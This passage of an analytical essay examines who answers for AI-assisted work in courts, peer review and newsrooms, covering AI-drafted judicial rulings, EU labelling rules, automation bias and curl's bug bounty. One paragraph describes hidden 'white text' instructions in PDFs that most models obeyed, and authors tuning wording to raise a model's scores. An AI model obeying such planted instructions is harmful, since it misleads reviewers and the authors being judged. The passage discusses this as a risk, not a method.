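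Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, issued an order on 20 July that stopped the state from enforcing a law against diversity programmes. A law clerk had used the AI search tool Perplexity as what Wingate called a "foundational drafting assistant" to compile public information from the case file. The draft had also missed the usual review. The errors across the two rulings included misquoted state law, references to people who had nothing to do with the case and invented quotations from the defendants, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges' Responses Owning Up to AI Use*.

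Above the Law, a legal news site, noted that both judges had at first called the errors clerical, perhaps to protect their junior staff. They described the AI use only in October, after Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the committee, wrote to ask. News From The States reported that his letter to Wingate was a general inquiry, not a subpoena, so Wingate could have declined to answer it.

The consequences recorded by that October were mild. Both judges had withdrawn a ruling and lost some reputation, and both changed their procedures. Neals had told staff about his ban on AI orally and now put it in writing. Wingate, whose chambers had no AI rule according to The Washington Times (2025), began requiring a second independent review of every draft and printed copies of every cited case.

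Lawyers have paid thousands of dollars for similar conduct, even when a colleague made the mistake. Bloomberg Law's *Lawyer in AI Misuse Case Fined Over Subordinate Supervision* (2026) reported that a federal magistrate judge in California fined Lenden Webb in April 2026, mainly for failing to supervise a colleague who had filed invented citations. Neals and Wingate had also let a junior's unchecked work go out in their names.

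Some of the difference is justified. Withdrawing a ruling repairs most of the harm, and both judges withdrew theirs. If other branches of government could fine judges for errors, they could use the fines to punish judges whose rulings they dislike, and Wingate's order concerned a law that divided people along party lines. Discipline by fellow judges would threaten judicial independence less. Grassley argued in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges’ Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings* that judges should be held to a higher standard than lawyers because their rulings bind people. He is right about the stakes, since a judge can ignore a false citation in a brief, but the parties have to obey an order until someone overturns it.

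False citations also reach rulings through the lawyers. In a dog custody dispute, a San Diego court commissioner, who has since become a judge, approved an order that contained a fabricated citation. A California appeals panel fined the lawyer $5,000 and warned that judges must verify authorities before they sign, according to Daily Journal's *Commissioner, now judge, approved order with fake AI case citations* (2026). In Georgia, a court order denying a murder defendant a new trial contained many false or misattributed citations from the prosecutor. The state's highest court barred the prosecutor from appearing before it for six months, according to Reuters' *AI errors in murder case lead to discipline for Georgia prosecutor* (2026).

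In both cases the person who signed the order could have checked it and did not. Lawyers have a duty to read the cases they cite, but the error became official only when a court adopted the citations. A judge who signs a lawyer's proposed order is relying on a draft by someone with an interest in the outcome, and arguably needs to check that draft more carefully than one written by a model.

### If nothing leaked and the model were more consistent

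Suppose a reviewer runs a model on a secure offline computer, so nothing leaks, and the model scores the same work more consistently than human reviewers do. That consistency would not be hard to achieve. NeurIPS, another leading AI conference, sent some of its papers to two independent committees in 2014 and again in 2021, and slides from NeurIPS show little correlation between the committees' scores. In 2014 the committees reached different decisions on roughly a quarter of the papers they both reviewed.

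If an AI tool could keep submissions confidential, rules that rest on confidentiality alone would lose their purpose. ICMJE's limit on uploading would no longer apply, since it covers only cases where a journal cannot assure confidentiality, although the journal could still set its own policy. NSF could approve the tool. The NIH's ban would still apply as worded, because it covers any use of AI to analyse an application, but the agency would need a new argument for it. The British funders' ban on entering applications into AI tools has no exception for secure ones, though the funders have already made such an exception for themselves.

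Consistent scores from an AI on a secure machine would not change the rules at the ERC, the ARC or ICML. The ERC's ban would still apply because it treats assessing merit as a human responsibility "regardless of data privacy settings". The ARC's instruction not to use AI in forming an opinion would also still apply. ICML already counts a self-hosted model as private, so a secure machine would not allow a Policy B reviewer to do anything new.

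The strongest argument against these rules concerns the people being judged. A researcher whose grant depends on which three reviewers happened to be free gains little from all three being human. AI can also read every application carefully, which tired volunteers do not. The AI conference AAAI generated a review for each of the 22,977 papers in full review for its 2026 meeting in less than a day, in addition to the human reviews. Authors and committee members who answered a survey found the AI reviews useful and preferred them to human reviews on technical accuracy and suggestions for research. This does not show that the AI reviews would have picked better papers, but it is evidence against the assumption that authors want only human comments.

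The evidence is also good for AI that checks human reviews. In a randomised trial at ICLR 2025, an AI system privately suggested improvements to more than 20,000 reviews, such as making a vague criticism more specific. The reviewers had already formed their opinions and were free to ignore the advice. About 27% of those who received suggestions revised their reviews, and researchers who did not know which version was which found the revised ones more informative.

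The ERC would forbid something close to this, since its reviewers may not ask an AI whether a review misses important points. It argues that deciding what is important is part of the reviewer's judgement. That is true, but reviewers still use their own judgement when a colleague on the panel mentions a flaw they overlooked. If the model is secure, the ban on checking denies applicants better reviews and gives them little in return. The real danger is that a reviewer adopts the model's view without having one of their own. The Swiss order of work, in which the reviewer's own opinion comes first, would guard against this.

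A ban on scoring is easier to defend, even for a consistent model, because consistent scores can still be wrong. A model that undervalues an unusual method will do so every time, whereas an author rejected by one set of human reviewers can try elsewhere and meet people who think differently. If every journal and funder used the same few models, a good but strange idea might be rejected everywhere. In tests, several models also favoured senior authors with strong publication records, enough to change the outcome for borderline papers. Human reviewers have the same bias, but to varying degrees.

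Authors can also manipulate a model in ways that would not work on a person. ICML caught reviewers using AI by hiding instructions in PDFs, which most models followed. An author could use the same trick to ask for praise. The English judicial guidance warns judges about this "white text", which is invisible to a human reader. Software can strip out hidden text, but authors would then look for visible wording that raises the score. If reviewers ran a fixed model on their own machines, authors could test their wording on the same model.

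These objections are practical, and better evidence could weaken them. NeurIPS designed a randomised trial for its 2026 reviews that should provide some. According to NeurIPS, the trial assigns volunteers to review a paper unassisted, using a language model freely, or using a model with structured guidance. Senior reviewers then assess the reviews without knowing which kind they are reading. The trial tests whether AI help improves reviews, but it does not test a model that scores papers alone.

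The claim that people are owed a human decision, however accurate a machine might be, seems weak in peer review. Authors choose to submit, never learn who rejected them, and can go to another journal. They can reasonably demand a competent reading and an editor who will answer for the decision, and a responsibility rule provides both.

The claim is much stronger in court, where the losing side cannot go elsewhere and the state enforces the result. Hard cases often depend on what a vague law should mean, or on how much mercy someone deserves, and there are no agreed answers to test a model against. The people affected can at least ask that whoever decides holds the office lawfully, listens to their side and can be persuaded. Senator Grassley made the point about office in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use*, saying that the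 Senate confirms judges and "not computer software".

The most serious objection to requiring a human judge is that a correct verdict from a machine would be better than a wrongful conviction by a person. Where the question is purely factual, such as whether two signatures match, this is a good reason to let judges consult accurate tools. But an appeals court would still need someone who could explain why the tool's result justified the verdict, and a defendant would still need someone to argue with about it.

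## Editorial responsibility in newsrooms

Editorial responsibility means that a newspaper answers for its stories as an organisation, whoever wrote them. *The Economist*, for example, prints most of its articles without a byline, but anyone who objects to one can still write to the editor, ask for a correction or sue the company.

Publishers already answered for unsigned editorials, news agency copy and columns by outside contributors, so an AI-drafted story leaves no obvious gap in accountability. IPSO, a regulator of British newspapers, states in *Does AI-generated content change editorial standards?* that responsibility "always rests with the publisher". It applies its accuracy rules to everything a regulated paper publishes, whatever tools the staff used, and can make the paper print a correction.

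Someone still has to act for the organisation. At the BBC, the Director-General is editor-in-chief and ultimately responsible for all editorial content. The BBC's accuracy guidelines, *Section 3*, also require a senior editorial figure to be accountable for deploying each AI system and for its continuing use. This is sensible because one faulty tool can put errors into hundreds of stories whose editors had no part in choosing it.

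American newspapers have no equivalent of IPSO. Many journalists there follow the Society of Professional Journalists' code of ethics, which the society is revising for the first time in 12 years, mainly because of AI. Like earlier versions, the draft is a voluntary guide that nobody can enforce, according to Noveck (2026), in *For a century, journalists have had a voluntary ethics code*. American outlets therefore answer mostly to their readers and, if a story defames someone, to the courts.

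### What newsrooms let AI do

In 2023 the Associated Press (AP), the American news agency, barred its staff from using ChatGPT and similar tools to create publishable content, according to The Decoder's *Associated Press sets its standards for generative AI*. Bauder (2023) reported that an AP executive expected to update the guidance every three months. By July 2026 the agency allowed AI in most stages of production, according to MediaPost's *AP Revises Its AI Newsroom Guidelines* (2026). The *Columbia Journalism Review*'s *How to Develop AI Guidelines* (2026) collects the current rules at several other outlets.

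| Organisation | AI may help with | AI may not | Human check |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP | Early research, transcription, translation, summaries, headlines | Replace original reporting, fact-checking or editorial judgement; generate images | A journalist reviews every output |
| Reuters | Headlines from press releases, translation, company summaries | Generate or alter news images | Newsroom editors oversee its use |
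| Bloomberg News | Analysing large datasets, research, routine tasks | Write or edit a story from scratch | Nothing goes out without human oversight |
| Axios | Suggesting headlines and image descriptions, some data graphics | Generate text | Reporters edit the suggestions |

AI transcription causes the least disagreement, since a reporter can check the transcript against the recording. Even *The Guardian*, previously one of the more restrictive papers, accepted it in March 2026, along with AI image descriptions and analysis of parliamentary documents. State of Digital Publishing, a trade site, reports that each use still needs human oversight and explicit permission.

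AP treats translation more cautiously because it can change a story considerably. When the agency began using AI to translate its English stories into Spanish, its Spanish-language staff edited the results, according to America's Newspapers' *AP updates guidance on generative AI standards*. AP also lets a model suggest headlines, which an editor reviews, according to Associated Press' *Updates to generative AI standards*.

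Reuters sells news to financial traders, who pay for speed, and it automated some of its work long before ChatGPT. The Baron's *AI at Reuters* (2023) reports that editor-in-chief Alessandra Galloni told staff in 2023 that "autonomous news content" might be new elsewhere but was a longstanding practice at Reuters. Roush's *How Reuters is using artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes her on the agency's automated headlines from company results and central bank statements. Thomson Reuters' *The tools that keep Reuters journalists and its customers ahead* describes how the parent company also uses AI to summarise companies that Reuters could not previously cover.

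News organisations disagree most about using AI to draft stories. Bloomberg and Axios rule it out, but *The Plain Dealer* in Cleveland does it routinely. Its editor, Chris Quinn, explained in February 2026 that some of its reporters gather facts and hand over their notes, an AI system turns the notes into a draft, and people check and edit it. Quinn argues that this gives reporters more time for reporting. Under the test for whether AI is substituting for a person, this looks like help, because readers of a local news story are mainly judging the facts. It would look more like substitution in an essay or a profile that depends on the writer's eye for detail.

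None of these organisations needs a special rule for quotations, since journalists' rules prohibited invented quotations long before AI. AP's 2023 guidance helps apply that rule by treating anything a model generates as unvetted source material. A reporter who asks a chatbot for the best lines in a speech therefore has to find each one in the speech before using it.

Newsrooms come closest to a human-only rule in their policies on images. AP ruled out generated images from the start, according to News Machines' *How the Associated Press Built its AI Strategy Without Breaking Trust*, and Trend Hunter's *Reuters Utilizes AI for 'Pure News, Straight from the Source'* describes a similar policy at Reuters. The *Asahi Shimbun*, one of Japan's largest newspapers, adopted rules on 1 November 2026 that keep images and video its reporters make with AI out of its journalism. As with clinical images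 in medical journals, the reason is that a news photograph is a record of something that happened.

Editors also keep the decision to publish, with one large exception for chatbots that answer readers' questions. The Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet* has a chatbot that has answered seven or eight million questions, its former AI director Martin Schori told CJR. No newsroom could review that many answers before readers saw them. Poynter's *Template for a public newsroom generative AI policy* (2025), a model text from an American journalism institute, accepts that chatbot answers may appear without prior review if the tool has safeguards and editors monitor it. The outlet is still responsible for every answer, but because no person approved them, editors can defend only their choice of tool and how closely they monitor it.

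### What they tell the audience

Most of these outlets tell their audience about AI use only when it contributes enough to the work. Reuters discloses a tool when its use is "material to the result", according to the memo published by Talking Biz News, and Bloomberg labels significant uses. The *Asahi Shimbun* sorts AI uses into supporting, organising and generating, and explains the use to readers when generation plays a large part, according to Media Innovation's *朝日新聞、取材・報道でのAI利用指針を策定 生成関与時は読者に説明* (2026).

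The BBC requires any use of AI in its content to be transparent and clear to the audience. A line in the credits can be enough, but the item itself needs a label if AI could materially mislead people. According to IBC, a broadcasting trade publication, the labelled items include AI live text commentaries and interviews in which AI has swapped a contributor's face to protect their identity. Some items now carry a hexagon icon and the words "How we used AI".

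These policies can be hard to apply on deadline. A review of studies by CNTI (2026), a research centre on news and technology, found that newsroom policies stress principles and values but often lack practical guidance. Some editors prefer general principles. Tav Klitgaard, who runs the Danish outlet Zetland, told CJR that detailed rules go out of date quickly and that he doubted anyone ever looked at Zetland's policy. Principles may work well in a small newsroom where people talk daily, but they give a freelancer or a night editor little help in deciding what counts as "material".

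### The European rule on AI-written news

Article 50(4) of the European Union's AI Act requires "deployers", the people or organisations that use an AI system in their work, to label AI text on matters of public interest. The requirement does not apply if a human has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it.

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) describes. The amendments postponed the duty in Article 50(2), under which the makers of AI systems must put machine-readable marks on the output. Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to Faegre Drinker (2026). *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from Slovenia's regulator, AKOS, confirms that the delay does not extend to the other transparency duties,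 so publishers have had to follow Article 50(4) since 2 August 2026, as Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) also concludes. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

The European Commission (2026) explains the duty in guidelines. A publisher needs to consider a label only if all of these are true:

1. An AI system generated or altered the text.
2. The deployer has published it, so that a fairly large and open-ended group of people can read it, free or for payment. Private messages and internal company documents do not count.
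3. The text aims to inform the public, by conveying knowledge, opinions or facts.
4. It concerns a matter of public interest. The Commission reads this broadly, to include politics, public health, the environment and consumer safety, as well as economic or cultural developments open to public debate.

An AI summary of a newspaper's own report on a town council decision meets all four conditions. A fantasy novel does not, nor does a chatbot's news summary that only the person who asked for it can see. This duty therefore probably does not apply to *Aftonbladet*'s chatbot, although another part of Article 50 requires people to be told that they are dealing with an AI system.

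If a text meets the conditions, the publisher must label it clearly, where readers will notice the label without special tools or extra clicks. No label is required if both a human has reviewed the text or exercised editorial control over it, and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. A separate exception covers uses that the law authorises for fighting crime. The editorial exception applies only to text, so an editor's approval does not remove the need to label a deepfake, meaning a realistic AI image, video or recording that could pass for real.

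In news, accountability can thus replace disclosure of AI use, whereas medical journals generally ask for both. This difference can be defended. A journal's editor and referees can use a declaration to decide what to examine more closely, but newspaper readers seldom have access to the sources, so they depend on the outlet's checks. Newsroom reviewers are also often checking someone else's writing, while scientific authors mostly check their own work. And if publishers had to label every article produced with any use of AI, most articles would soon carry labels, which would do little to help readers decide which ones to doubt.

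The drawback is that readers cannot distinguish a reviewed AI article from one that a person wrote, or from an unreviewed AI article whose publisher is breaking the law. Under the guidelines, the publisher should make it easy to find the identity and contact details of whoever holds editorial responsibility, so readers have someone to complain to. These details can appear in a website's terms and conditions, but an AI label may not be hidden there.

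### Whether a quick look is enough

If an AI system drafts an article on a city budget and an editor only corrects the grammar before publishing it, the article needs a label. The Commission excludes from human review any checks that are "superficial, solely formal or procedural", as well as approval without real engagement with the content.

An editor who reads every sentence attentively, finds the story plausible and publishes it without looking anything up also falls short of human review, which requires at least fact-checking. The editor would have to compare the figures with the city's documents and know enough about the subject to judge them. An editor who did this in ten minutes would qualify, since the Commission sets no minimum time.

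Checking by a second AI system does not replace human review. The Commission's examples of inadequate review include a set of articles that another AI system reviews and edits before a person checks the grammar. California's appeal court took a similar view in *Noland*.

A publisher can also lose the exception if an AI system makes a substantive change after the editor has properly reviewed and approved the text, which then counts as AI-generated again. Many news sites could do this by accident. For example, a newspaper whose software adds a bullet-point summary to each approved article must either have somebody check the summaries or label them.

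Editorial control is the alternative to human review, but the Commission requires the editor to exercise that control in practice, not merely hold the power to reject a story. It says that an editorial policy alone is not enough. Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update* likewise advises companies that the exception needs substantive review. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, but national authorities will use them when they enforce the Act. The European Commission (2026) approved the content on 20 July and said the guidelines would apply only after formal adoption, once every language version was ready. By early November the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) described them as adopted and offered nearly all the translations.

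The exception will be difficult to police, because a review leaves little trace in the finished article. The Commission lets publishers cite existing professional standards to show that they comply. It also backs a voluntary code of practice that requires signatories to keep policies for human review and lets media companies rely on their existing editorial procedures, according to IRIS Legal Observations' *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. An authority will therefore often learn that nobody checked an article only when something in it turns out to be false. Even then, the offence is the missing label, so a publisher does not break Article 50(4) if a careful editor misses an error or if articles labelled under the rule contain mistakes that nobody checked for.

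### A reading list of books that did not exist

On 18 May 2025 the *Chicago Sun-Times* included a 64-page summer supplement in its Sunday edition. The supplement recommended 15 books, ten of which did not exist. It attributed invented titles and plots to real novelists, including Isabel Allende and Andy Weir. Readers posted photographs of the page two days later. *The Philadelphia Inquirer* had distributed the same material.

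Neither paper's newsroom had produced it. A freelance writer compiled it for King Features, a Hearst-owned company that sells ready-made content to newspapers. The writer admitted using AI for research and not checking the results. King Features said it had a strict policy against this and the writer had not disclosed the AI use, and it ended its relationship with the writer.

Nobody on the Chicago paper's editorial staff had read the supplement before it went out under the paper's name. Melissa Bell, chief executive of Chicago Public Media, the non-profit that owns the paper, said the company had wrongly assumed that its supplier had an editorial process. The paper apologised, removed the supplement from its digital edition and did not charge subscribers for that day's premium content. It also promised to hold outside material to its own standards.

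The freelancer made the error, but editorial responsibility stayed with the newspapers. Each company in the chain had relied on the one before it to check. King Features had an internal ban on AI and still passed the list on. The European exception would not have covered the supplement, because no person had reviewed it, though a publisher might argue that a list of beach novels is not a matter of public interest.

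### Invented quotations

The technology site Ars Technica covered an AI agent's February 2026 attack on Scott Shambaugh, a matplotlib maintainer. The article attributed quotations to Shambaugh that he had never said or written, and he pointed this out publicly. Ars Technica withdrew the article. Its editor-in-chief, Ken Fisher, apologised to readers and to Shambaugh, and explained that an AI tool had generated the quotations, contrary to the site's rules.

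The reporter responsible, who specialised in AI, said he had been working while ill and had tried to use an AI tool to pull exact quotations from Shambaugh's blog. When that failed, he turned to ChatGPT and ended up with paraphrases that he mistook for Shambaugh's own words. He said the colleague who shared the byline had no part in the mistake. By early March the reporter no longer worked at the publication.

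His account shows why quotations are risky to delegate to a language model. He thought he was copying text, which seems safer than asking a model to write it, but models generate text even when asked for an exact extract. A paraphrase in quotation marks looks like a real quotation and may express the source's opinion fairly, so even an editor who knows the subject might not notice it. Comparing the words with the blog post would have taken a few minutes.

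The *Wisconsin State Journal*, a newspaper in Madison, dismissed a journalist after a story about a local development included a business, its owner and a quotation from the owner, all invented by AI. Matthew DeFour of Wisconsin Watch, a non-profit newsroom, told CJR that his outlet would have caught that kind of error, but that its reporters were still worried enough to ask what their own policy was.

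In all three cases the publisher answered to its readers, or at least lost credibility with them, but the person who lost work was the one who had used the tool. That is partly fair, since each of them could have checked. Bloomberg states the same principle in advance by making every journalist responsible for every word they publish. But dismissing the writer does not explain how the errors got past everyone else. A newspaper that publishes an invented business owner has a problem with its own checking, as does the law firm that dismissed its clerk over false citations.

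### Who decides how a newsroom uses AI

Publishers argue that because they answer for what they publish, they should choose how to produce it. Journalists can reply that they are the ones who lose their jobs when something goes wrong, and that readers will blame them for errors in text they never saw. In the United States, unions have begun to write limits on AI into their contracts.

The first major test was at Politico, which covers American politics. Its contract with the PEN Guild, its journalists' union, required 60 days' notice before the company introduced technology that would significantly change their work. The contract also required any use of AI in newsgathering to meet Politico's ethical standards and involve human oversight.

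In 2024 Politico published live AI summaries of the Democratic convention and the vice-presidential debate. In 2025 it gave paying subscribers a tool that generated policy reports from its journalism. The union brought a grievance over both, saying that when users asked the tool about organisations that do not exist, including a guild of basket weavers, it described their lobbying aims.

The contract required human oversight only for newsgathering, so the dispute depended partly on what counted as newsgathering. In late 2025 the arbitrator held that capturing a live event to summarise and publish it was newsgathering under the contract, and ruled that Politico had broken it. The arbitrator also found that AI had the advantage in speed, but that its output in these cases could not match human work for accuracy and accountability.

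The ruling enforces a promise the company had made and binds only Politico and the union, so it does not establish a general right to human review. It does show that a contract can make a newsroom's own principles enforceable. Politico's editors could have broken an ethics code without penalty, but a union with a contract can take the company to a forum that questions it and issues a binding decision. By Bovens's definition, this is fuller accountability than most readers can impose.

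Journalists can also help write the rules before anything goes wrong. Wisconsin Watch gave its union and management equal representation on the committee drafting its policy. *The Wall Street Journal* put both sceptics and enthusiasts on its AI task force, according to Tess Jeffers, who leads its newsroom's work on AI.

Two Democrats introduced the FAIR News Act in New York's legislature in early 2026. As introduced, the bill would have required a human employee with editorial control to review AI-made news content before publication. It would also have required labels on content that generative AI had substantially created, and notice to journalists about how their employer used AI. The bill resembled the journals' approach more than the European one, because a publisher that reviewed an article could still have to label it.

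A law of this kind would face a constitutional challenge in the United States. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that required newspapers to print replies from candidates they had criticised, partly because it intruded on editors' work. A state that told editors how to approve their stories, or what to print above them, would have to explain why its law was different. Union contracts avoid this problem because the publisher agrees to them, but they protect only newsrooms that have a union.

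## Whether the accountable person can really check the work

*More Effort or a Different Model?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, November 2026) studies how AI systems review faulty patches. An AI agent wrote the analysis scripts, computed the statistics, drew the figures and drafted the paper. For one research question, AI models also coded the results into categories, and one of the models under test settled the disagreements. The researchers state that "no person checked these codes", but that they reviewed the analysis and "take full responsibility" for the paper.

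The main objection to rules that hold a person responsible for AI work is that they don't ensure that this person can understand, check or stop what the AI does. The signature then makes unchecked work look checked. If something goes wrong, the penalty may fall on someone who had little chance of preventing it.

### Nobody to blame, or the wrong person

People usually hold a machine's operator responsible if the machine works as its manual describes, and its manufacturer if it does not. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that machines that learn upset this arrangement. He imagined a vehicle on Mars that records what each stretch of ground looks like and how hard it was to cross, and chooses its route accordingly. It drives into a hole. The operator on Earth did not steer it there, and the programmer can say that the software was sound and that the vehicle acted on what it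 had learned after landing. Neither had enough control to deserve the blame.

Matthias rejected the obvious remedy of having a human expert check the machine's decisions. In a footnote about software that diagnoses lung cancer in places without a senior pathologist, he argued that nobody would need such machines if each one could have an expert beside it. His argument applies less to documents, because nothing happens to a draft brief until a lawyer files it, and the lawyer can read it first. But if checking a draft takes as long as writing one, the AI has saved no time, and the person who signs will be tempted to skip the check.

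Matthias feared that nobody would answer for what machines do, while Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, feared that the nearest person would be blamed. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's "moral crumple zone", a human operator with limited control absorbs the blame for an accident, which protects the reputation of the technology.

One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, and the autopilot handed control to two fairly junior pilots who had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated systems. They raised the nose when they should have lowered it, and the plane stalled. News reports concentrated on the pilots' mistakes. Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them,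 but not yet on this plane. Elish objects that responsibility stayed with the pilots when control had spread across many people and systems, though she does not deny that they made mistakes. US aviation rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, much as Rule 11 makes a lawyer responsible for a brief.

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, which is mainly about autonomous weapons, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) try to define the control that a responsible person needs. They argue that having a person "in the loop" is not enough, since someone whose only job is to press a button when a light comes on controls very little. They set two conditions for meaningful control, tracking and tracing.

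Tracking means that the system responds to the facts and human reasons that matter in the situation. One image program learned to tell wolves from huskies and got the answers right, but it did so by looking for snow in the background. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. A language model that produces a case name because it looks right in the sentence fails in a similar way, even when the case happens to exist.

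Tracing means that one can follow what the system did back to at least one person who understands its abilities and knows that others may hold them responsible for what it does. This person need not be in control when the harm occurs. A drunk driver may be unable to steer, but is responsible for the crash because they had decided to drink and drive. Similarly, the lawyer in *Noland* did not know that ChatGPT invents quotations, but he chose to file briefs he had not read.

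Tracing fails when the people who understand a system are not the people who take responsibility for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but leave its use to commanders, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. The same can easily happen with an AI company and a customer who signs whatever the company's model produces.

### How well people catch AI errors

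People who check a machine's work are prone to automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as relying too much on automated output and discounting information that contradicts it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that this bias can lead people to follow wrong advice, or to miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. In an experiment described in the safety report, 2,784 people reviewed suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. They were less likely to correct the wrong ones if doing so took extra effort or if they viewed AI favourably.

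Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, measured how a checker's tools affect the result of the check. They showed 162 people in the United States AI-generated answers to questions about three popular science articles, such as where a study took place or what it found. On average, 30% of the answers were plausible but wrong. One group could open the full article, a second saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and a third saw another AI's explanation of the answer.

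| What the checker saw | Seconds per correct judgement | Answers accepted | Wrong answers caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 71.5% | about 74% |
| Three matching paragraphs | 33.0 | 64.7% | about 81% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 | 86.5% | about 40% |

The last column is calculated from the published averages. The people who saw AI explanations were fastest and about as confident as everyone else, but they missed more than half of the errors. Their overall accuracy was not significantly lower, because they rarely rejected a correct answer. They were members of the public with little at stake, and a lawyer whose licence depends on the answer would presumably try harder. Still, the researchers had told this group that a different AI would check each answer, and many commercial tools now offer similar reassurance.

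In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI advice, sometimes under time pressure. In 67 of the 560 assessments with AI advice, they changed their minds about whether the share was above or below a 25% threshold. They corrected an error in 29 of those cases and abandoned a correct judgement in 38, or about 7% of the 560 assessments. Time pressure did not make them abandon correct judgements more often, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

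Warning people about AI's mistakes helps only a little. Scientific American describes an experiment at Boston University in which researchers warned students that ChatGPT summarises academic sources inaccurately and struggles with complex mathematics. The warning made students check the summaries more often but had no significant effect on the mathematics. Some students said they already trusted AI's mathematical ability, and some cited the time limit, which the researchers had set to imitate real deadlines.

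In a randomised trial described in Minnesota Law's *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning*, about 100 law students synthesised source materials, applied them to a client's problem and revised a memo. Those who used AI for the synthesis did better later, apparently because they understood the rules better. But the stronger writers sometimes did worse after using AI to revise, according to the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, which suggests fatigue, time pressure and too much deference to the AI as causes. People who are good at a task are therefore not always good at overseeing an AI that does it.

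*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) summarises a controlled study of code review in which expert developers were given reviews written by a language model. They found a larger number of minor problems than without the reviews, but not of serious ones, and they saved no time. The AI's comments had drawn their attention to the parts of the code it mentioned.

For scientific writing, the evidence comes from surveys rather than experiments, and it suggests that authors and reviewers each leave the checking to the other. In *GhostCite*, 41.5% of 94 authors surveyed said they copied reference entries without checking them, and 76.7% of 30 reviewers said they did not check references thoroughly. For *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (2026), Fang, Xu and colleagues interviewed 12 reviewers in computing and surveyed 203 more. The interviewees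 said they lacked time, often did not know the field well enough, and regarded references as the author's job. Of six conferences whose reviewing guidelines the team obtained, only ICLR told reviewers to look up cited work. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) lists 100 fabricated citations in papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2025.

### The arithmetic of checking

Suppose a lawyer uses a model to draft a brief in five minutes, and the brief cites 30 cases. For each case, the lawyer needs one minute to confirm that it exists and nine more to find the quoted passage and read enough around it to see whether it supports the argument. Checking all 30 cases takes five hours, 60 times as long as the drafting. These figures are assumptions, but ten minutes per case is not excessive, since Irons's volunteers needed 45 seconds to check one short answer against one short article.

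Before AI, the lawyer would have read most of these cases to write the brief, so writing it and checking it were largely the same work. Slow drafting also limited how many briefs a lawyer could file.

If the firm takes on ten times as many briefs, the model can draft ten of them in 50 minutes, but the lawyer needs 50 hours to check them. A lawyer who still has only five hours can spend one minute on each citation. That is enough time to find that a case does not exist, but not that it says something different from what the brief claims. The higher volume therefore leaves no time for the check that requires a lawyer, only for one that a database could have done.

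Extra time would not entirely solve the problem. Suppose one citation in 20 is faulty. That seems modest, since commercial legal research tools hallucinated on 17 to 33% of queries in an evaluation cited by *Commit or Abstain?* (2026). If the lawyer catches nine faults in ten, one citation in 200 will still be faulty after checking. A brief with 30 citations then has a 14% chance of containing at least one fault, and a batch of ten such briefs has a 78% chance. A lawyer could therefore make a reasonable inquiry and still file a false citation.

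How much people check also depends on how reliable they think the AI is. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) simulated this with AI models as reviewers, so it illustrates the consequences rather than human behaviour. When the simulated reviewers believed the drafting system's error rate was 3% but it was really 30%, 29 of 40 looked nothing up. They saved 21 minutes of checking per draft but let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of drafts. Assuming each error wastes 600 minutes, they lost an average of 135 minutes per draft.

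Checking a text also costs more than writing it when AI does both. *VEX-Bench* (2026) had models generate misleading articles and an AI agent fact-check them. An article from Claude Sonnet 4.5 cost about 1.4 cents to generate and an estimated 17.9 cents to check. For the cheapest models, checking cost more than 100 times as much as writing. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that when the cost of producing work falls faster than the cost of verifying it, businesses come under pressure to use the work unverified.

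### The end of curl's bug bounty

Volunteers who maintain open-source software have dealt with this imbalance for longer than most. In April 2019, the project behind curl, a widely used program for transferring data over the internet, began paying people through the company HackerOne for reporting genuine security flaws. It stopped on 31 January 2026. *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), a post on lead developer Daniel Stenberg's blog, daniel.haxx.se, called the decision "an attempt to reduce the terror reporting".

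Stenberg had written in a July 2025 post that only about 5% of that year's reports described a genuine vulnerability. Each report occupied three or four members of a seven-person security team for at least half an hour, and sometimes up to three hours, each. Even at the low end, that is 30 hours of skilled work for every genuine flaw. AI did not cause all of this, since Stenberg classed only about a fifth of the reports as AI slop, and people sent bad reports long before chatbots. But a false report that sounds expert takes longer to dismiss than an obviously ignorant one.

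Someone who sent curl a false report risked almost nothing, could send another the same day and might get paid. Ending the payments removed the incentive while still letting honest researchers send reports. According to *curl security moves again* (2026), the project first moved its security reports to GitHub, decided this was a mistake, and returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without a bounty.

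AI has also helped curl. Stenberg told a conference in February 2026 that the project had fixed more than 100 problems found by AI tools, according to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming. He added that the tools still "need a human brain to filter, assess, fix". The useful findings and the useless reports may well have come from similar models, but nobody had tested the claims in the useless reports before passing them on.

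### Making the check possible

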